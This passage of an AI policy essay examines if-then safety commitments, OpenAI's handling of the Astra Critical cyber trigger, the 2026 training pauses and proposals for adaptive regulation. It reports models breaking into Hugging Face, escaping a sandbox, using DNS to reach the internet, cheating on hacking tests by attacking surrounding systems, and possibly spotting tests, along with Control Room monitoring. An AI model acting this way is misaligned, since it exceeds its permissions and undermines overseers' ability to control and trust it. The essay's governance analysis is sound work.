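- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when somebody gives it only a broad goal.

If a model reaches this trigger, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In April 2025, OpenAI had no model that had reached the trigger, and it expected to update the framework before it had one.

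The signal came on the night of 6 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded after several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and extended automatic monitoring to every setting in which the model acted as an agent, including training.

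On 28 August, three weeks after the warning, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) formally confirmed that the model was Critical and announced that it would be released soon. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber abilities at first.

OpenAI based that decision on its own tests. Astra refused 91.5% of the attempted cyber jailbreaks in one test, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but Astra still complied with about one in twelve, so OpenAI also relies on filters and monitors outside the model. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did, but this result is reassuring only if Astra didn't recognise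 that it was being tested.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads the rule. On a generous reading, it did more than the rule required. The model was not formally Critical until 1 September, and by then OpenAI had put new controls in place. Within a day of the first warning, it had also stopped the work that did not meet them.

On a strict reading, OpenAI should have halted all further development of Astra until a Critical standard existed, but it let some training continue from the start. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the revision of the company's framework as future work. The strict reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "halt further development", though the generous reading fairly describes the rule's purpose.

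*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique, had already noted that the framework's sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Without such a level, OpenAI can decide for itself that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and outsiders have no number to compare with the result.

OpenAI also started late. It released its first model with High cyber abilities, one level below Critical, in February 2026, so it had six months to write the Critical standard before the warning about Astra. A planner using adaptive pathways would have made the High level the decision node for the next set of safeguards. OpenAI kept improving its cyber safeguards during those months, but it moved much of its research to more secure systems only after the warning, while the work was on hold.

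### The pauses of 2026

The Astra restrictions overlapped with a separate pause. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber test. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

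In August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the break-in and the early evidence about Astra. By September, it was describing the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also links the pause to a model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test software. The break-in was therefore probably the main cause. OpenAI's framework ties halts to what a model can do, so it didn't specify how to respond to this kind of incident.

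OpenAI reported that stopping caused great costs and delays to its research. The new monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work uses. OpenAI slowed down despite these costs, which counts against the claim that companies in a race never do.

A second incident followed in September. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a research model exploited a configuration error during training to get limited internet access. It contacted an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. A monitoring model detected the activity, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. Training resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

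OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, names the model as an example of what the company does when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. It doesn't link the decision to any capability threshold. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this at the time, so it was writing some of its standards in the same months it applied them.

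At the end of November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no particular incident or concern had caused the decision. He wanted better security and alignment, and would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

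| Episode | Trigger set in advance? | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Yes | Tests could not rule out help with weapons | Activated the promised safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, but no model had reached it | Higher levels looked too costly to meet alone | Withdrew the pledge to pause |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | No | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Paused some training for two weeks |
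| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes | Tests could not rule out Critical cyber abilities | Paused part of the work on Astra |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No | Model reached the internet | Paused training until 1 October |
| OpenAI, autumn 2026 | No published threshold | Model needed more time to meet safety standards | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Management wanted more safety work | Delayed training by at least six weeks |

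Only two of the seven responses clearly followed a trigger that the company had set beforehand. Haasnoot and colleagues would call most of the others ad hoc. The companies were at least willing to stop, and OpenAI stopped quickly, but they chose the length of each pause themselves. None of the pauses with a known length lasted more than a few weeks, whereas protection against the best-resourced attackers takes years to build.

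Investors may also mind delays less than companies fear. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before it announced its delay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That rise doesn't suggest that a six-week delay has to be ruinous, though one day's trading is weak evidence because prices move for many reasons.

### Have the triggers of 2020 already fired?

Some people who worry about AI argue that companies should act as if they had made commitments that a sensible person would have written in 2020, before money or pride was at stake. One likely commitment is to pause if an AI system shows what looks like deception, or pretends to share its developers' goals. Models have since done this or come close, so on this "retroactive if-then" argument, developers should pause now. They could resume once AI safety researchers had agreed on the right safeguards and the companies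 had put them in place.

The argument is a clever answer to time inconsistency. A company that keeps rewriting its policy can always find a reason to dismiss the latest alarming result, but it can't change what people would have written in 2020.

Nobody can be sure what triggers they would have written in 2020. Someone who already knows what models can do may imagine triggers that models have passed and forget the ones they haven't. A fairer test uses rules that companies actually wrote. One is Anthropic's trigger for models that can copy themselves. Anthropic downgraded it in 2024, explaining that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. If people can set a trigger that they discussed and published in the wrong place, an imagined one from 2020 deserves even less trust.

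The words "looks like" also make the trigger very sensitive. Researchers can often get a model to deceive someone in an artificial test, and such results vary greatly in how worrying they are. The argument's supporters accept this because they think developers should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for proof. Such a precautionary trigger would probably fire for every leading model. The condition for resuming is also hard to meet, since AI safety researchers agree on little, so the pause might never end. In practice, the proposal is a fixed action, and it would be clearer to defend it as one.

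But the argument is stronger for July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. This evidence went well beyond suspicious answers in a test, and it is hard to imagine a careful list from 2020 that would have excluded it. OpenAI did pause, so the remaining disagreement is about how long the pause should have been and who should have decided when to end it.

The retroactive argument is therefore a weak way to set policy, but it is a useful check. A company that wants to relax a threshold could ask whether its staff would have accepted the change two years earlier. If they wouldn't have, it should be able to name the evidence that changed their minds.

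### What would make a promise hold?

Reformers usually propose laws, outside auditors, evaluators who work inside the company, or promises that depend on what competitors do. Each can change the balance between h, r and c.

A law can do the most, because it adds penalties for breaking a promise and also makes domestic competitors stop. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. On 30 November, he proposed that US legislators adopt five rules:

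- Companies assess the risks of a model before they train it, use it internally or release it.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, carry out mandatory tests.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future models.
- The authorities can block the training or use of a model that passes certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

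The last rule is an if-then commitment that somebody other than the company would enforce. Anthropic has started to apply a weaker version of the waiting period to itself, 14 days instead of 60 to 90. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that critics of Amodei's earlier proposals questioned whether tighter regulation might restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the rules. The concern is reasonable, since Anthropic would help shape standards that its smaller competitors would have to meet.

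An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Donald Trump has used the risk that China will catch up as an argument for lighter rules. Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, so that American companies have a larger lead and can give up some of it for safety. This would help only if the lead lasted and the companies chose, or were required, to do so.

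The existing agreements are much weaker. Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. California's SB 53 requires companies to follow the safety frameworks they publish under it. But in May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how it complies with such laws, and it keeps the practices that go beyond them in its Preparedness Framework. A company can therefore break one of its more ambitious promises without necessarily breaking the law.

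Legislators can change their minds too. Kydland and Prescott proposed making rules slow to change, for example by delaying new ones for two years. Two years is too long for AI, because a bad rule could do a great deal of damage in that time. But a company or legislature could require six months' notice for any change that weakens a safeguard, and let changes that strengthen one take effect immediately. Under that rule, Anthropic would have announced the end of its pledge in August 2025, and outsiders would have had time to respond.

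Outside auditors raise r by making it harder for a company to break a promise quietly. Anthropic has agreed to an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. It also promises a fuller review when a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their criticism. But Anthropic chooses them, and they can't stop a release.

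Evaluators who work inside a company learn about problems sooner because they don't have to wait for the company to write a report or release a model. If they stay for long, they may come to see things as the company does. They too can only report what they find, unless a law or contract gives them the power to stop the work.

Promises that depend on competitors' actions address the fall in h. Besides its two conditional promises to delay, Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match any single competitor safeguard that is clearly better than its own and costs no more, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. OpenAI's clause instead lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. To do this, OpenAI must confirm the facts, announce the change, keep overall risk from rising meaningfully and stay more protective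 than the other developer.

Anthropic's clause can therefore raise standards, while OpenAI's limits how far they fall. Both clauses require good information about competitors, which the companies lack. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

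OpenAI now proposes common thresholds so that careful companies don't fall behind competitors. Each company would have to show adequate safeguards before its models crossed the next threshold. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

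Conditional promises would work better if evaluators at every leading company used the same tests and shared the results. Each company could then see whether the others had stopped. The companies would still decide whether to pause, so a government that needs a pause must be able to order one.

Technology can remove one source of delay. OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that can stop any research job within 35 seconds. The software that runs a model needs permission from Control Room before it produces an answer, so if Control Room fails, the model can't answer. This would help to contain another break-in. But people at OpenAI still decide when to restart the work, and the pressure to do so will be greatest when a competitor is close behind.

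## What would an adaptive plan for AI do now, and what would it leave to triggers?

An adaptive plan for AI would start now on anything that takes years to build, such as backup systems for hospitals and power grids, secure storage for AI models, and ways to check whether other countries have slowed down. It could leave restrictions on particular models to triggers, as long as officials already had the legal powers and staff to impose them. Nobody appears to have published a complete plan of this kind. The cyberattack plan below is an invented example.

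### How far researchers have got

Researchers have written a lot about why AI policy should be adaptive but have done little of the planning. None of the main efforts includes a pathways map or a trigger that anyone has tested, and the only one with a working model and results is about a different problem.

Lempert recommends that experts use several models, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with decision makers and the public. Anyone applying this general advice to AI would still have to supply the scenarios, actions and thresholds.

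Others have proposed online that somebody simulate AI policy, with companies, governments and the public as separate agents, and run the simulation tens of thousands of times to find out when each policy fails. They list the parts such a simulation would need but don't build it. The researchers who simulated the Waas could start from the physics of a river, which is much better understood than how a company reacts to a rival's new AI model. That is probably one reason this work hasn't gone further.

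*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) presents a model of how much authority an organisation should give AI systems as evidence about them accumulates. In simulations with synthetic data, the organisation delegated more as the evidence improved, and the method gave early warning of some failures. A manager might find the model useful, but a legislature couldn't use it to decide when to license AI models.

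*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) comes closer to a plan. Its framework has six layers, including monitoring of what AI can do, if-then triggers, and a review every three or six months. Xavier wants it to remain usable whether AI progress slows down, continues or accelerates. But the framework sets no values for the triggers, so each ministry would have to decide how many incidents justify suspending a system. Xavier also acknowledges that the framework is untested.

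Existing rules have the same gap. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compared four prominent frameworks, including the EU AI Act and China's interim rules on generative AI. All four can change, but none specifies what information would prompt a change. It is unclear, for example, what the EU would need to learn before removing a use of AI from its high-risk list. Kolt and colleagues don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules written to cover every contingency also have limits. They may be right, but if a regulator has full discretion over when to change its rules, nobody can tell whether a change is overdue.

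RAND has done the most practical work. In its "Day After AGI" exercises, 10 to 16 people spend two hours advising on an imaginary AI crisis, often playing the US president's senior security advisers. RAND's Rich Girven reports 52 runs in a year, with nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four of these runs. The players first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many thought existing capabilities would not be enough, and that nobody might be able to respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems, backups for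 critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis.

The exercises are useful evidence of what experienced people find missing when a crisis begins. They don't test triggers, because the attack has already happened when the exercise starts. RAND (2025) also ran a pilot workshop in which people imagined a future they wanted and described pathways to it. These pathways were more like stories than a map with tipping points.

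### An illustrative plan for cyberattacks

Suppose a government wants to limit the harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks until 2036. It defines success as no attack that causes more than $10 billion of damage in the country, and none that cuts off electricity, water or emergency care for over a million people for more than 24 hours. Karnofsky used the same $10 billion figure for his tripwires. The government counts any attack this large as a failure unless investigators can show that AI played no real part in it. Otherwise, officials could fail for years while arguing about what caused the damage.

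The government has four actions to choose from:

| Action | Adaptation tipping point | Lead time | Signpost and trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the strongest cyber abilities to vetted users | Anyone can download an equally able model | 1 month | Cyber tests can't rule out OpenAI's Critical level |
| Forbid developers to publish the weights of such models | An equally able model comes out abroad | 1 month with a law in place, 25 without | Cyber tests place a downloadable model at the High level |
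| Harden essential services with faster repairs, offline backups and manual controls | Attackers can keep services down for over 24 hours | 24 months | None, because work starts now |
| Slow the training of stronger models, jointly with other countries | A major developer carries on in secret | 1 month with an agreement and inspectors, years without | In twice-yearly drills, operators need over 12 hours to restore services |

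The evidence is strongest for the access limits. OpenAI announced its limits for Astra 25 days after the first warning, so a month is realistic for a company that already has filters and monitoring.

The trigger for the publication ban is based on a single case, in which six months passed between OpenAI's first High model and the Critical warning about Astra. If downloadable models improve as fast, a trigger at the High level would give six months' notice. That is enough time to apply an existing law but far too little to pass a new one, if that takes 24 months, as Transformer warned it might. The other lead times and all the limits on hours are guesses.

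The government also needs to know how long the access limits will work. Suppose downloadable models match Astra either six or 18 months after September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Hardening has to be finished by the time they match it, so its decision node comes 24 months before that. The last two rows assume that the government starts hardening in December 2026.

| | Downloadable models six months behind | Downloadable models 18 months behind |
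|---|---|---|
| Access limits stop working | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| Latest start for hardening | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Time without adequate protection | 21 months | 9 months |
| The same, if a publication ban delays downloadable models by a year | 9 months | None |

The latest start has already passed in both scenarios, so there is no point in waiting for a better estimate of the lag. The publication ban mainly gains time, like action B on the map in the 2013 paper. A year's delay is an optimistic estimate, though, because a national ban doesn't bind developers abroad. The government can also harden hospitals and the power grid first. If that takes 12 months, they will be ready in December 2027, three months before the access limits fail in the faster scenario, provided the ban works.

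The preferred route therefore starts with access limits, moves to a publication ban, and ends with hardened services, with a joint slowdown in reserve. People with different values could choose other routes. Someone who values open models might reject the ban, pay for faster hardening, and accept a longer period of danger. Someone who doubts that operators will ever keep up with AI attackers might want the slowdown first. All of them would still want hardening to start now.

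If the time operators need to restore services doubles every six months, the drill trigger at 12 hours leaves six months before outages last 24 hours. That would give officials enough time to use an agreement prepared in advance, but not to negotiate one.

The plan also needs a condition for relaxing the access limits, because they keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems as well as from attackers. The government could widen access after two successive drills in which the attackers use the restricted model without limits and operators restore every essential service within six hours. It would bring the limits back if restoring services took more than 12 hours in a later drill. The gap between six and 12 hours keeps one unusual drill from switching the rule on and off. The limits should also end if anyone can download an equally capable model, since they would then burden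 defenders without stopping attackers.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that legislators should treat AI policies as provisional and build in, from the start, ways to revise or reverse them.

Signposts can also stop working. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that rules based on ever larger training runs may no longer fit if progress comes from other sources. If a law required cyber tests only for models above a certain amount of training compute, it would hit a tipping point when a model below that limit reached the High level. Testing a sample of smaller models, as in the licensing example, would guard against this.

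### What has to exist before a trigger fires

An action can wait if officials could still complete it between the trigger and the harm. The access limits pass this test only because developers have already built the filters, and the publication ban passes only if legislators have already passed the law. Five kinds of preparation fail it in almost any plan for AI:

- Monitoring: evaluators can't detect a trend from one reading, and METR needed 85 days for its investigation at Anthropic. They need access and a baseline well before the readings become alarming.
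- Legal authority: a regulator that has to ask for new powers when the trigger fires adds the whole legislative process to its lead time.
- Trained staff: somebody has to interpret the tests and inspect the developers. Many of RAND's players noted that most AI talent works in the private sector, so a government may have to arrange its help in advance.
- Model security: if thieves take a model's weights, nobody can get them back. A slowdown would also make theft more attractive, because rivals could use the stolen model to catch up while its developer stood still.
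- Verification: a country that slows down needs to know whether others have done the same. Inspectors have to know where the large data centres are and how to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary use.

The US government has been able to restrict AI models within weeks because it already had a law to use. According to Fortune (2026), export controls put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for several weeks. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials found that it had similar abilities. But export controls are poorly suited to a danger that may arise inside the country, and a power to restrict access doesn't necessarily allow officials to stop training.

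A second RAND scenario shows why verification matters even without a treaty. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players advise the US government on the path to AGI. As Girven summarises the scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within 12 months, while an American company claims to have reached it already and asks for help. Across six runs, the players repeatedly raised the need for credible technical verification. Without it, a government might respond to a trigger that a company had set off by exaggerating its progress.

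The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports similar conclusions from a September 2025 meeting of about 80 people from government, industry and research. Its options for the US government include signposts based on what AI can do, independent testing, contingency plans, and a trusted channel for information from developers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, funded the work and helped organise the meeting. That may have influenced who came, though the options are modest.

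Even well-prepared organisations can make plans that conflict. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry of if-then plans. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do in a set of scenarios, at what threshold, and with what resources. The authority running the registry would look for gaps and conflicts. In the cyber plan, it might find that hospitals expected to restore their systems with help from a cloud provider that planned to shut down the same machines.

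Mengesha also suggests that organisations post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger fired. Bonds would make broken promises more expensive, but they would also give organisations a reason to file vague or undemanding triggers, so the authority would need the power to reject plans.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories said that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing such work.

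The signatories asked for an option and left open when to use it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi, who supports the letter, argues that this let people sign even if they thought it wasn't yet time to intervene. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development, which blurs the difference between asking for an option and asking for its use.

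They want governments involved because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even though both would gain from cooperating. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved.

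It would be sensible for companies to start this work voluntarily, since they know their own computing systems best. They could work out how to prove to a rival that a training run has stopped without revealing how they train their models. They can't give each other legal permission to coordinate or bring in foreign governments, so voluntary work can shorten the lead time but can't finish preparing the option.

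In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, policy researchers at the Institute for Progress, find three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down is a good way to address the risk. They stress that slowing AI could delay new medicines and cheap robotic labour, but they still want the United States to take low-regret actions now, because the right choice may look very different once automation is close. Someone who doubts the first two claims can accept this argument if the preparation is cheap enough.

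### Is preparation always worth it?

The Federation of American Scientists calls its options "no-regrets" actions. That is too strong, because every one of them costs something even if nobody ever uses it. Building an option to slow AI is worthwhile on average if

q × b > k + a + s

Here q is the chance that the option is needed and works, b is the harm it then prevents, and k is the cost of building it. It is easier to forget a, the expected harm from officials abusing the new powers, and s, the expected harm from companies taking more risks because the option exists.

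With invented values of 10% for q, 20 for b and 1 for k, the option gains one point if a and s are zero, but loses half a point if they add up to 1.5. If AI progress turns out to be slow, q is zero and the whole right-hand side is regret. The case for preparation therefore depends on keeping k, a and s small.

The expense is the least worrying of the three, although it is ongoing. Mengesha notes that without steady funding, live monitoring declines into periodic check-ins that give no early warning. Governments first cut the budgets of programs that attract little attention, which includes a monitoring office until its trigger is met.

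Concentrated power is a more serious objection. A government that can stop any large training run can also stop a political opponent's, or let a favoured company's continue. The Federation also suggests a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, to combine intelligence with planning. That might speed up a response, but it would put much of the information and influence in one place. Backups for hospitals carry almost none of this risk. For the more dangerous powers, legislators could reduce the risk by requiring officials to publish the test results they rely on, and by letting any halt expire after 30 days unless a court or the legislature extends it.

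Preparation can also give companies an excuse to keep scaling, which means training larger and more capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, but doing so didn't commit them to anything. A company can support work on tools for slowing or stopping AI development, tell legislators that the problem is being handled, and keep scaling faster. Nobody has shown that the letter had this effect, and both companies have since paused or delayed some training. Still, a critic can reasonably ask what will happen if the tools are never ready.

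Legislators could answer that question by setting a deadline and a default rule that applies if it is missed. For example, if inspectors can't verify a slowdown by the end of 2027, the rule could bar developers from training models beyond a certain level until inspectors can. Companies would then be worse off if they delayed the work on verification. The default is itself a trigger and could fail like any other, but it depends on a date and on whether that work is finished, which are much easier to check than an AI model's abilities.

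### The case for restricting AI now

Some people think the time for triggers has passed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible. On this view, making the risk very small requires many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the two countries probably need an agreement. A pause would provide more time and show China that the United States was serious.

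If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. The proposal is therefore an adaptive plan that starts with the strictest action and has a trigger for relaxing it. The Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence has a similar structure. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and strong public support for it. Over 50,000 people have signed the call, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

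Lifland makes a fairly conventional argument about lead times. If making superintelligence safe takes ten years and somebody could build it in three, the decision to act was due seven years ago, and any signpost would now come too late. Amodei disagrees mainly with the assumptions. In a passage Lifland quotes, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first and AI has great benefits. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise.

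The argument for acting early doesn't require such a long lead time. Kolt and colleagues note that when harm spreads from system to system, delay multiplies it, while the cost of early action often only adds up. Suppose a failing AI system does $1 million of damage in its first week and the damage doubles every week, while extra safeguards cost $5 million a week. Ten weeks of safeguards would cost $50 million, but after ten weeks without them, the damage would reach $1.024 billion a week.

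They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best at the start, when officials know least. Intervention can become harder to justify as evidence accumulates, because it becomes less effective. In Fisher's model, by contrast, a government that waits can still act on everything it learns.

The comparison is strongest for connected systems where a fault can spread. It is weaker for a general pause, whose harms may also compound, because research builds on earlier research and a country that falls behind may find it increasingly hard to catch up. Lifland's plan addresses the risk of falling behind, but it depends on the United States noticing in time that China has continued development, which again requires verification.

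Lock-in, like option value, can be used to argue for acting early or for waiting. A company or government that gained a decisive lead through AI might be able to prevent anyone from challenging it, which would justify acting before the evidence is complete. But *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warns that early interventions can also have lasting effects that are hard to correct through later regulation. An early restriction is easier to defend if it is temporary and has a stated condition for ending.

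Unconditional action is therefore easiest to justify when the harm is irreversible, the protection takes longer to build than the danger takes to arrive, and officials can lift the restriction later. A ban on publishing the weights of Critical cyber models meets these conditions fairly well. A worldwide halt to AI research meets the first two if Lifland is right about alignment, but lifting it might be harder than he expects, because the countries would have to agree that resuming research was safe.

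### Fixed protections where nobody can agree on a trigger

Sometimes the parties agree that a danger exists but can't agree on what level of it should trigger a response. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg on climate tipping points, in which players had to contribute enough as a group to avoid a catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Each player expected the others to contribute too little. AI companies and governments have at least as much reason to doubt one another.

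They could instead adopt a small set of protections that don't depend on any reading. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues for making resilience and risk management core elements of national AI strategy. The set might include tested backups for essential services, secure storage of model weights, mandatory incident reports, and checks by DNA manufacturers on orders for dangerous sequences. Most of these would also help against ordinary criminals, hostile states and accidents, so even people who think AI risk is overblown could support them.

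The set has to stay small, because a long list of fixed rules would bring back the disagreements about cost that the set was supposed to avoid. The set would also leave some dangers almost untouched. For example, backups can restore a hospital's records after an attack, but they can't stop an AI system that has already spread through the world's networks.

Fixed protections also go out of date. If the parties can't agree on a trigger for replacing them, they may still agree on a date for reviewing them, as the Dutch do every six years. Xavier's interval of three to six months suits AI better. But if models go from High to Critical cyber abilities as fast as OpenAI's did, even a six-monthly review held on time could come too late for anyone to prepare new protections.
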